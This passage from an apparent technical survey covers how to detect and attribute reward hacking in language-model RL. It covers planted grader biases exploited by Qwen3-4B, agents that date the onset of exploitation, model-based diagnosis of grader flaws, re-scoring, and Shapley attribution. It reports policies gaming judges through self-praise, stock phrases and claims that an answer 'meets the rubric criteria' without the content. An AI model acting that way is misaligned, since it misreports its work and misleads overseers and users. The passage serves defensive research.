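Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time. The lexical bias rewards particular words or stock phrases, the tone bias rewards blessings and similar pleasantries, the self-praise bias rewards remarks commending the answer itself, and the format bias rewards a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections. They used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, which tests instruction-following, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. The policy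 exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task set. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. They think this is because those behaviours are rare in answers to such tasks.

Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's score on the HealthBench benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average excess had passed a threshold and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

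| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Some onsets are much sharper than others. Across the twelve pairs of thresholds, the start of lexical exploitation on HealthBench varies only between steps 91 and 95, while the start of format exploitation on VerInstruct varies between steps 301 and 443.

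The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly a behaviour was associated with genuine success over the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It divides the odds that a successful answer shows the behaviour by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, where success means a clean score above 0.5. If half of the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones end with a stock phrase, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2.

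Within each set of tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a behaviour along with the good answers it often accompanies, making it common enough to be exploited early. But only two of the six ratios are above 1, both only slightly. The figures fit better with the other half of their explanation, that self-praise started late because it tended to accompany worse answers, so training initially discouraged it.

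The pattern is weaker when runs from the two sets of tasks are compared. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than lexical on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but started much later, at step 316 instead of step 133. The same reversal appears with a bonus of 1.0. Wang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the relation held after repeating two of the runs with a smaller and a larger bonus. One possible reason for the reversal is that the format is hard to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. Exploitation of the format also spread far more slowly once it began, whatever the size of the bonus.

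Entanglement makes early exploits harder for an investigator to spot than later ones. When a pleasant closing phrase is as common in good answers as in bad ones, few people notice it starting to spread, though the policy may already be earning the bonus for it.

### Good dates and wrong names

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could date the onset from the log alone. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent was given the step number, prompt, output, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. It could open any checkpoint, run its own statistics and keep a list of hypotheses. For comparison, they gave the same log to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested two simpler monitors, one with access to the scores and one without. Both read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced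 steps.

Over the six runs, the detection agent's dates were off by a total of 120 steps with one underlying model and 167 with another. The coding agents' totals ranged from 198 to 420 steps. The most accurate coding agent used the same model as the detection agent that was off by 120 steps, so the specialised procedure itself improved accuracy. Both simple monitors missed three of the six runs entirely, and access to the scores did not help.

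In the traces that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent samples checkpoints from the whole run, forms a guess about the exploit, measures how common it is at several steps, and then narrows the search to the steps where it becomes more common. In an early trial, an agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints put the onset at step 631, where the exploit was already obvious, instead of at the reference step of 116.

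The detectors were much less reliable at naming the flaw. Wang and colleagues did not grade the names but published them beside the planted biases. In the HealthBench run with the self-praise bias, one version of the detection agent placed the onset only one step off but named a format template as the flaw. In the run with the tone bias, the two versions were off by 7 and 15 steps and named padding and verbosity. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, one version cited the correct evidence, the phrase "feel free" spreading at the end of answers, but classified it as length inflation.

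Length came up repeatedly, although none of the planted bonuses rewarded it. It looks like a side effect, as with the idle signature at the top of the invented ranking, because a closing phrase or a paragraph of self-praise makes an answer longer. Length could also be partly the right diagnosis, because the clean judge might favour long answers. In that case, the policy was exploiting a second flaw that nobody had planted. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

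That uncertainty is a small example of the problem that CHERRL leaves open. Every run contains one planted bias, the detection agent has been tested only on such runs, and Wang and colleagues leave composite biases to future work. Adding a second bonus to the reward would be easy, and the log would record how much each bonus contributed. But two bonuses that are added together are additive flaws by construction. To test whether a detector can handle masking, the test bed would also need bonuses that overlap or depend on each other.

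### A confound that observation could not resolve

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports the same difficulty with length in real model outputs. It audits sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in eight versions of Google's Gemini models. A language-model judge scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more sycophancy. No policy was trained on these scores, but someone investigating a reward gain would also ask whether the judge responds to the behaviour itself or to the length of the answer.

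In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer answers tended to receive higher sycophancy scores, with a modest correlation of 0.178. Some kinds of prompt draw longer answers than others, so Keough also calculated the correlation within each of the seven prompt categories to control for this. The correlation was much stronger in some categories, reaching 0.548 for prompts in which the user claims authority and 0.510 for requests to help with something unethical.

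Keough suggests that the judges may mark long answers as more sycophantic because they are long, or that long answers may contain more flattery, since praise takes words. When users asked for praise of their own abilities, however, the correlation between length and sycophancy was −0.163, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. The judges are therefore unlikely to respond to length alone in every category, but they could still do so in the other six.

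More data of the same kind would not help much. Separating the explanations requires comparing long and short answers that contain equal amounts of flattery, and for nearly all of the responses, the only measure of flattery is the judge scores. A small panel that included Keough and three family members rated 73 responses, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the judge scores (0.23). Keough concludes that a study to settle the question would have to hold length fixed by construction. Such a study would be an experiment, since the answers would have to be produced for it.

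### Using a log to choose the next test

Training logs are useful for identifying which flaws a policy might be exploiting and when the behavior began, but even convincing candidates need checking. Yan and colleagues asked three developers of their Diplomacy environment to rate 54 hypotheses about how the policy had changed in training. The developers rated the hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the log as the most helpful. Yan and colleagues then tested whether hypotheses helped another language model tell which of two excerpts came from earlier in training. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses written from summaries significantly improved its answers, compared with 26 of the 29 built from groups of related features that a separate model had detected in the text.

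It can be hard to tell from a log whether a change in behaviour is an exploit at all, let alone which flaw it exploits. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a blog post about a very small model that plays a word-guessing game, tries to judge new policies using only an older policy's games. The method reweights each recorded move by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make it. The reweighting broke down for every policy known to be exploiting the score, because the old log contained too few of the moves the new policy preferred, but it also broke down for the best honest improvement. None of six diagnostic statistics could distinguish exploitation from a harmless change of similar size. The study used a single training seed, and the exploiting policies learned from a scripted teacher because seven attempts to produce them by reinforcement learning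 had failed.

Dates can show that a flaw did not start the exploitation, which association cannot. If a signature was still rare when the excess reward first appeared, the flaw behind it did not cause that first rise, although it may well account for the excess now. Checking the dates would have prevented the mistake described earlier for the two patterns in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, where the final outputs suggested the wrong starting flaw. This check fails when two signatures rise together, as the duplicate messages and diary entries did.

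All of this requires saved outputs from the middle of the run. Investigators can then use the dated log to choose the samples most worth grading again with individual flaws fixed: one from just before the onset, one from just after it, and one from the end of training.

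## Finding the sets of flaws that fit the evidence

After regrading saved answers with different sets of flaws closed, an investigator needs to work out which flaws could have produced all the results. Engineers face the same problem when several parts of a circuit may have failed at once. They use model-based diagnosis, which compares what a device did with what a model of the working device predicts, then searches for sets of broken components that would explain the difference.

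### Conflicts and diagnoses in a small circuit

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) both use a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. With the inputs given, each multiplier should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of multipliers M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. But A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12.

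A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. {A1, M1, M2} is one, because A1 would output 12 instead of 10 if all three worked. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must output 4 for A1 to output 10. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should then output 4 + 6 = 10, but it outputs 12. So {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict set, even though A2's output looks normal.

Every conflict set contains at least one broken component, so an explanation has to include at least one component from each conflict set. A set that does this is called a hitting set. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure, with all other components working, is consistent with the model and the observations. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, which would miss a conflict set if any component were removed.

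The procedure for finding them builds a tree:

1. Take one conflict set, here {A1, M1, M2}, and start a branch for each component in it.
2. For each branch, look for a conflict set that it has not yet hit. A1 and M1 also belong to the other conflict set, so {A1} and {M1} are finished diagnoses.
3. M2 does not belong to {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so extend its branch with each of those four components in turn.
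4. Drop {M2, A1} and {M2, M1}, because each contains a smaller diagnosis. {M2, A2} and {M2, M3} remain.

The circuit therefore has four diagnoses, two with a single fault and two with a pair of faults. The tree grows one level at a time, so it produces single faults before pairs, and an engineer who considers three simultaneous faults too unlikely can stop at pairs. The procedure doesn't need a list of conflict sets in advance, because a theorem prover computes each set when the search needs it. In another of Reiter's examples, the search computed only two of the twelve conflict sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the published algorithm can miss some diagnoses, and they corrected it.

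### The same reasoning on a grader

Nobody appears to have published a model-based diagnosis of a training grader, so this adaptation of the method rests on argument rather than published results. The known flaws take the place of the components. A working component corresponds to an idle flaw, which makes no difference to the scores of these outputs, whichever other flaws are open. If all the open flaws are idle, the excess reward is zero, so any set of open flaws that produces an excess is a conflict set.

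Suppose the investigator regrades the customer-support answers twice, once with only the length flaw (L) and the confidence flaw (C) open, and once with only C and the citation flaw (K) open. Both regrades show an excess, so {L, C} and {C, K} are conflict sets. Their minimal hitting sets are {C} and {L, K}. Either confident wording explains both results, or length explains the first and unchecked citations explain the second.

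### Choosing the next test

De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by how much uncertainty it should remove. They give each possible set of faults a probability p and measure the uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is highest when all the sets are equally likely and falls to zero when one is certain. For each available measurement, their program works out the possible results and the entropy that would remain after each, then averages those entropies, weighted by how likely each result is. It picks the measurement with the lowest average. It plans only one step ahead because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

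For the judge, opening only C distinguishes the two minimal diagnoses. If {C} is right, L is idle and closing it changes nothing, so there must still be an excess. If {L, K} is right, C is idle and there will be no excess.

Opening L alone or K alone would also separate these two, but the larger sets {L, C}, {C, K} and {L, C, K} fit the evidence too. If each flaw is as likely to matter as not, each of the five sets has a probability of 20%. Opening C alone should then remove 0.68 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.57 for L or K. C removes more because its result is unpredictable only if all three flaws matter, while the result for L is unpredictable under two of the five sets.

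The choice of test depends on the starting probabilities. If each flaw has only a 10% chance of mattering, L and K become slightly better tests than C, at 0.46 bits against 0.42. De Kleer and Williams take their starting probabilities from component failure rates and assume components fail independently. There are no such rates on record for grader flaws, and independence is doubtful when one change in a policy's style can exploit several flaws at once.

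### Where the smallest explanation fails

The judge's excess is 10 when only C is open. This rules out {L, K} and leaves {C} as the only minimal diagnosis. An investigator who accepted this diagnosis would close C and find that 10 of the 22 points remained, because the policy still gains them through L.

The investigator mistakenly recorded only whether there was an excess, not how large it was. The sizes rule out {C} before the third test. If C were the only flaw that mattered, the excess would be the same whichever other flaw was open with it, but it was 10 with L and 22 with K. At least one of L and K must therefore matter, and {L, K} is a third conflict set. No single flaw is in all three conflict sets, so the minimal diagnoses are now the three possible pairs.

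The third test shows that K matters, because opening it alongside C raises the excess from 10 to 22. The minimal diagnosis is now {C, K}. It still misses L, because C gives 10 points with or without L. Finding L requires a test with C closed, such as opening L alone, which also gives 10. Using the amounts finds more flaws than a yes-or-no record does, but it can't replace a missing test.

Reiter gives a similar example from the circuit. All four diagnoses imply that M2 outputs either 6 or 4. If an engineer measures the output and records only that it is wrong, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} remain possible. But if the measured value is 5, all four are ruled out and replaced by four new diagnoses with three faults each. Reiter proved that when every existing diagnosis predicts whether a result will occur, any new diagnosis must consist of one that the result has ruled out plus at least one more fault.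 An engineer therefore can't rely on just eliminating diagnoses from the first list.

Even with a complete set of yes-or-no results, the diagnosis would leave out K. Regrading with each of the eight sets of flaws would show that L alone and C alone each produce an excess, so every diagnosis would have to include both. {L, C} is then the only minimal diagnosis, and repairing that pair removes the whole excess. When an excess requires two flaws together, the same method returns two diagnoses with one flaw each, although both flaws contributed to the reward. A developer can use this list to find the repair that takes the least work, but not to attribute the reward to particular flaws.

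Minimal diagnoses are shorthand for a longer list, because in the basic theory adding a component to a diagnosis gives another set that fits the evidence. In *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) point out that this doesn't hold in general, and propose a different shorthand called kernel diagnoses. For a grader, the larger set may not fit the evidence if one flaw blocks another. For example, if a word limit is known to hide the closing summary of every answer, the investigator can't add the limit to a diagnosis in which that summary earns the reward.

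### Combining many observations

Each result so far has been an average over many answers. Diagnosing answers one at a time keeps the differences between them, but the investigator then has to combine the diagnoses. Software developers have the same problem when a program fails several tests.

*CFAULTS* (Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho, 2024) gives the example of a 16-line program that should print the largest of three numbers. All three of its "if" conditions are wrong, and it fails all three tests. The tool BugAssist diagnoses each failed test separately and ranks the diagnoses by how many tests they appear in. It produces 32 diagnoses and puts the pair of lines 4 and 13 first, because that pair appears for every test. Those lines read the input and print the third number, and neither contains a mistake.

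Another tool, SNIPER, combines every diagnosis of one test with every diagnosis of the others. The tests have 8, 21 and 9 diagnoses, which makes 1,512 combinations, of which 1,297 are distinct sets. One of these is the correct set of three conditions, and the other 1,296 are redundant.

Suppose three answers score too highly, and regrading shows that flaw P or Q could explain the first score, Q or R the second, and P or R the third. Ranking the flaws by frequency gives a three-way tie, since each appears in the diagnoses of two answers, and any single flaw leaves one answer unexplained. Choosing one possible flaw for each answer gives eight combinations but only four distinct sets, the three pairs and a redundant set of all three flaws. Diagnosing the three answers together gives only the three pairs.

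CFaults, a tool that Orvalho and colleagues built, does this for programs using maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT solver takes hard and soft logical constraints and must satisfy all the hard ones and as many of the soft ones as possible. CFaults makes one copy of the program for each failed test. The hard constraints require each copy to produce the correct output for its test's input. Each soft constraint keeps one statement switched on, and a statement that is switched off is off in every copy. The statements that the solver has to switch off are the diagnosis, which explains all the failed tests together.

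In *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to circuits and compared it with their own versions of the older methods, including HSD, the hitting-set algorithm that Ignatiev, Morgado and colleagues (2019) devised for multiple observations. The programs were student exercises, excluding those in which simpler checks had already found a problem, and each method had a limit of one hour per program.

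| Method | Student programs with a valid diagnosis |
|---|---|
| CFaults | 70.4% |
| HSD | 55.0% |
| BugAssist | 38.9% |
| SNIPER | 34.3% |

SNIPER produced redundant diagnoses for 55% of the programs it solved, in some cases up to 100,000 diagnoses where CFaults gave fewer than ten. BugAssist failed to return the best diagnosis in 9% of cases. But the single formula CFaults uses isn't always better. HSD succeeded on 80.1% of 12,147 faulty circuits, compared with 73.8% for CFaults.

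An investigator could write a program-based grader as logical constraints, but not a language-model judge. Reiter's tree can work without such constraints, because regrading the outputs replaces each call to the theorem prover. At each branch, the investigator can close the flaws on that branch and regrade the outputs with the rest open. If an excess remains, the open flaws form a new conflict set. Otherwise, the closed flaws are a diagnosis, provided that no open flaw is blocking another.

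### Faults that compensate for each other

All of these methods start from results that look wrong, so they can miss a fault if another fault cancels its effect. De Kleer and Williams planted such a pair of faults in the circuit with outputs of 10 and 12. M2's output is 2 too low, which lowers A1's output to 10. It should lower A2's output as well, but A2 is also broken and adds 2 too much, so its output is still the expected 12.

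They gave each component a 1% chance of being broken and let their program choose the measurements.

| Result so far | Leading diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measured | No fault | 0.951 |
| A1 outputs 10 | A1, M1 or M2 | 0.323 each |
| A2 outputs 12 | A1 or M1 | 0.478 each |
| M1 outputs 6 | A1 | 0.942 |
| M2 outputs 4, M3 outputs 6 | M2 and A2 | 0.970 |

After three measurements, the program assigned a 94% probability to a fault in A1, which was working correctly. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. With a 90% threshold, the engineer would have replaced the wrong part.

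A normal result can also discourage further checks. In another of their examples, a signal passes through four components and comes out as expected. Only a combination of faults could still be hidden, which is unlikely, so the program rates every further measurement as almost worthless.

*Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (Roos, 1993) uses normal results as evidence too. When a measured output matches its prediction, the components whose failure alone would probably have changed the output form a confirmation set. If faults can cancel, a confirmation set contains either no broken component or at least two, because it takes a second fault to cancel the first. Finding every combination that meets this condition takes a lot of computation, so as a shortcut Roos favours components that belong to many conflict sets and few confirmation sets.

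A normal result is stronger evidence when the output can take many values. Roos considers it very unlikely for errors to cancel out in that case, but not in digital circuits, where a signal is either 0 or 1 and two errors easily restore the right value. By the same reasoning, a zero excess on a single answer is weaker evidence from a pass/fail grader than from one that scores out of 100.

For a grader, the natural counterpart of a confirmation set is a set of open flaws that produces no excess. The earlier judge, whose word limit keeps it from rewarding closing summaries, is an example if the text it leaves unread contains no mistakes. This example involves two flaws, so it fits Roos's condition.

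Roos's theory does not fit jointly necessary flaws. With only K open, the customer-support judge shows no excess, so {K} is a confirmation set with one member and the condition would wrongly clear K. In Roos's theory, a broken component produces an error by itself, which other faults may then hide, whereas K produces an excess only when C is also open. A zero result can therefore clear a flaw only for the combination of open flaws in that test.

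### What a circuit has and a grader lacks

The circuit methods depend on a reliable model of correct behaviour. De Kleer and Williams can diagnose a faulty multiplier without knowing how multipliers fail, as long as they know that a working one turns 3 and 2 into 6. For a grader, the clean score has to serve as that model. If the reference grader is too harsh, the procedure treats the open flaws as a conflict set and attributes to at least one of them an excess that none of them caused.

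They also assume that a component doesn't change its behaviour between measurements and that measuring doesn't affect the device. Regrading saved answers meets the second condition, but a language-model judge may violate the first by giving the same answer different scores at different times. A difference between two amounts, such as the 10 and 22 that exposed K, counts as a conflict only if it is larger than this variation.

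Reiter's theory requires a complete list of the components that might fail. Reiter notes that it can't handle bridge faults, in which two wires that should be separate are touching, because the connection isn't on the list. The list of grader flaws contains only those that someone has found, and no regrade will reveal a flaw that also inflates the clean score. If human reviewers still find overscored answers after the investigator has closed every listed flaw, no combination of listed flaws fits the evidence, and the procedure returns no diagnosis. The investigator then needs to look for another flaw before dividing up the reward.

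## Re-scoring the same outputs with flaws repaired

The customer-support example began with a complete table of eight excess values. For a real grader, an investigator has to measure that table by re-scoring, which means grading a fixed set of outputs again with different flaws open. The policy gets no further training. The procedure is:

1. Save the outputs that the starting policy and the trained policy give to the same prompts.
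2. Build a version of the grader for each set of open flaws, from the clean grader to the one that scored the training run.
3. Test each version on outputs with a known correct score.
4. Score every output with every version.
5. For each output, subtract its clean score from its score under each other version. The mean of these differences for a set S is v(S).

Step 3 is needed because a faulty repair can look like a flaw. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a repair loop for coding tasks that runs each new test on the reference solution and on the exploit it targets. The test is wrong if the reference solution fails it, and it hasn't fixed the flaw if the exploit still passes. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a check that takes less work. Language models often reproduce a developer's bug fix exactly, and a sound test suite should pass those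 copies, so the share that fail shows how often the suite rejects correct code.

The same grader versions also score the starting policy's outputs, because only the increase in v(S) over the starting policy came from training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly scores both policies' outputs for each test sample with the training reward, then counts hacks only where the trained policy's output scored higher.

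### A judge repaired in two steps

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with a language-model judge that marks answers against a rubric. One policy had first learned to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while it could see the rubric. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly described a good answer instead of giving one. Asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it stated that the derivation was there and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria," and the judge gave the answer full marks.

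A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses from step 600. The researchers re-scored these with the same judge, but told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. A script then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Scoring of the 4,096 responses | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.830 |
| New instructions | 0.422 |
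| New instructions and checked quotations | 0.404 |

The excess is 0.426, just over half of the original score. The new instructions removed 0.407 and the script a further 0.018, but these amounts don't measure the size of each flaw, because the script could remove only the credit that the instructions had left. The order of repairs matters in the same way for C, which looks more important to close once L is closed.

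For comparison, Wang, Shi and colleagues re-scored a differently prepared policy, and its mean score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search flagged only 1.7% of that policy's responses and the rest kept their original scores, so the mean could not have dropped by more than about 0.017. They would have had to re-score the unflagged responses to find out whether the new instructions also lower the scores of honest answers.

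In a separate run, the policy wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss, and the judge credited those too. Re-scoring the outputs with this flaw repaired cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. For their final comparisons, the researchers wrote a prompt for another judge that covers five flaws, including these two as well as padding and copied rubric wording. That judge returns one verdict with all five flaws left in and one with all five repaired. Thirty-two versions of the prompt, one for each subset of the flaws, would cover every combination.

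### Error bars

Answers usually differ from one another by much more than a repair changes any one of them. Comparing each answer with itself removes that variation. If the scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ under two grader versions and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference for one answer is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points under both versions of the grader. If the investigator grades 400 answers with one version and 400 different answers with the other, the difference in means has a standard error of 1.41 points. If the investigator instead grades the same 400 answers with both versions, and the differences between each answer's two scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 6/√400, or 0.3 points. The 95% interval shrinks from about ±2.8 points to ±0.6.

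That calculation treats the answers as independent, which is wrong if the set contains several answers to each prompt. *Decided or Open?* has the same problem because it includes repeated fixes for one bug, so it uses a paired bootstrap that resamples whole bugs. For a grader, the investigator would draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each drawn prompt with all their scores, and recompute v(S). After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The same draws give intervals for interactions.

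With pass/fail graders, an exact McNemar test uses only the outputs whose verdict changed. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare versions of a checklist on the same reports. In one comparison, the revised checklist failed 12 of 36 correct reports that the original had passed, and no report changed the other way. A split that lopsided has a probability of 0.0005 if changes in both directions are equally likely. A split of four to none has a probability of 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance.

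The judge also adds noise. When Asgari and colleagues reran the same checklist, up to 3.2% of the answers to individual checks changed. Scoring the outputs twice with the same grader version shows how much difference to expect from noise alone. Interactions are noisier than v(S) because each one combines four scores. If the noise in each score is independent, the noise in a single answer's interaction has twice the standard deviation of the noise in one score.

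### Dividing the 22 points

With all eight values measured, the investigator can calculate how much each flaw adds in every setting of the other two. For the customer-support judge, the points added are:

| Flaw opened | Neither other flaw open | One other flaw open | Both others open | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 (with C), 10 (with K) | 0 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 0 (with L), 22 (with K) | 12 | 11 |
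| K | 0 | 0 (with L), 12 (with C) | 12 | 6 |

The last column averages the four settings equally, and this is the main effect in a full factorial experiment, one that tests every combination.

Shapley values instead average each flaw's contribution over every order in which the flaws could be introduced, which is six orders for three flaws. For each order, the investigator starts from the clean grader, reintroduces the flaws one at a time, and credits each with the points it adds at that step.

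| Order of opening | L | C | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, K | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| L, K, C | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| C, L, K | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C, K, L | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| K, L, C | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| K, C, L | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 11 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 22, so the Shapley values must too. For n flaws, the general formula for flaw i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Among three flaws, the weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The main effect replaces all of these weights with 1/4.

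The two methods agree here because no interaction involves more than two flaws. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, sets out the algebra for climate simulations, where researchers switch factors such as carbon dioxide and land use on and off. Any such table splits uniquely into one term m(T) for each set T, so that v(S) is the sum of the terms for all the sets inside S:

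m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) v(U), summed over every set U inside T.

The customer-support judge has four nonzero terms: 10 for L, 10 for C, −10 for the pair L and C, and 12 for the pair C and K.

A term for a set T of flaws takes effect only when the last of them opens. In a random order, each member of T is equally likely to be last, so its Shapley value includes 1/|T| of the term. Its main effect includes 1/2^(|T| − 1) of the term, because that is the fraction of settings in which all the other members are open. Both fractions are 1 for a single flaw and 1/2 for a pair, but the methods differ for three flaws, where the fractions are 1/3 and 1/4.

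The coding grader with three flaws is an example. Its program passed either by overwriting the tests unnoticed, which took two flaws, or by forcing the exit code to zero, which took the third. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the exit-code flaw and 1/6 for each of the others, which add up to the one undeserved pass. The main effects, in the same order, are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25, so Shapley values are better for dividing up a total.

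They have two other properties that suit this problem, and main effects share both. First, the direction of the test no longer matters, because if the investigator starts with every flaw open and closes them one by one, each flaw removes on average exactly what it would have added. Second, the calculation is linear, so subtracting the starting policy's shares from the trained policy's divides the increase in excess during training among the flaws.

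The number of gradings needed for the full table grows quickly. Jansma ran all 16,384 combinations of 14 factors in a simple climate model and found that the factors' separate effects on a measure of warming above 2°C added up to only 77% of their joint effect. Grading 1,000 saved answers with that many grader versions would take over 16 million gradings. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that fractional factorial designs need fewer runs because they give up the estimates of some higher-order interactions.

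### What a single share hides

Suppose a redundant pair of flaws and a jointly necessary pair each add 10 points to an output's score. All four flaws have a Shapley value of 5, but removing the redundant pair's 10 points requires repairing both flaws, while repairing either flaw in the jointly necessary pair removes that pair's 10 points.

The customer-support shares have the same defect. A judge that independently added 5 points for length, 11 for confident wording and 6 for unchecked citations would have identical shares. Closing C and K would leave an excess of 5 under that judge but leaves 10 under the real one. Anyone who publishes the shares should also publish the interactions, or preferably the whole table of v(S). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the outcome of each validation stage for the same candidate fix instead of merging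 them.

Asgari and colleagues ran into this problem with real checklists. Their judge fails a report if any check fails it. Under this rule, if m checks fail a report, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/m of the credit. In their worked example, one check earns 0.83 of a report in credit, yet deleting it changes no verdict, because other checks also fail every report it fails. They then let a language model revise a checklist for spotting unfaithful answers, but blocked it from deleting any check that was the only one to catch something. The model deleted checks whose catches other checks shared. The revised checklist caught 83.9% of unfaithful answers, down from 89.3%, and also passed fewer faithful ones.

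A grader's construction sometimes shows in advance how its flaws will combine. When a program has to pass every test, a wrong program gets through only if every test that would have caught it is missing, so if there are several such tests, the gaps are jointly necessary for its pass. *Probe to Generate* (2026) counted such cases by rerunning the published patches of ten leading coding agents on test suites extended by two different tools and recording which patches both extensions rejected. The 1/m rule also applies here. If repairing any one of m gaps would be enough to reject a program, each gap gets 1/m of the undeserved pass, without running every combination.

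Graders that accept alternatives behave in the opposite way. In *SimHack* (2026), a program earns full reward if it passes either the true tests or a weaker loophole check. Each of the two training environments has one loophole. If a grader had both loopholes, repairing only one would not change the score of a program that satisfied both checks.

### Editing the answers instead of the grader

If nobody can repair the grader cleanly, the investigator can instead shorten a long answer, soften its claims or remove its references, then score it again with the same grader. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) edits features close to the three in the example. It adds a few explanatory phrases, changes the level of confidence or inserts a plausible academic citation, while keeping the factual content fixed.

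Masking also affects edits, so shortening a long, confident answer doesn't lower its score under the customer-support judge. A full test would need eight versions of each answer. An edit can also change the score an answer should get, for instance when shortening removes useful advice, so each edited version needs its own clean score.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues' *CoLD* (2025) lengthened steps from solutions to mathematics problems without adding content, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps more wordily. Reward models that score individual steps gave the longer versions higher scores. Duplication avoids the stylistic changes that a rewrite brings, but it may produce text that no policy would write.

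Rewrites rarely change only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. A reward model scored it −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make the review begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing only the two scores would conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points.

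Their correction is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is almost certainly right, because both have lost their typing errors. In general, for an answer that has the feature,

effect = score after removing and restoring the feature − score after only removing it.

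Reber and colleagues tested this by adding more and more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while the one from double rewrites stayed close to it. They also found that length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models of the time than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite or interact with the feature under study. The second assumption can fail when a grader's flaws interact. Suppose the rewriter makes everything it touches sound confident. A long, hesitant answer earns 10 undeserved points for its length. The shortened rewrite earns 10 for its confidence, and so does the version lengthened again. The method therefore finds no effect of length, even though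 the original answer earned its points only for length.

Newer work has mostly extended the search for features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that perfect one-feature edits are unattainable and trains reward models on approximate ones. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose which behaviours a reward model favours, without a predefined list. They test each proposal on a pair of answers by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With their best explainer for the reward model FsfairX, adding the behaviour raised the score in 65% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 59%, and both happened in 48%.

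He and colleagues count a proposal as confirmed only if it passes both tests. They use the rest as examples of bad explanations, though some may be real flaws. For example, the customer-support judge might compare a long, confident answer with unchecked references to a short, hesitant one with none. Length fails the removal test and citations fail the addition test, so only confident wording would be confirmed. Imperfect rewrites could also explain many of the split results, and the two causes can't be separated using the published rates.

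### Scoring with a reference panel

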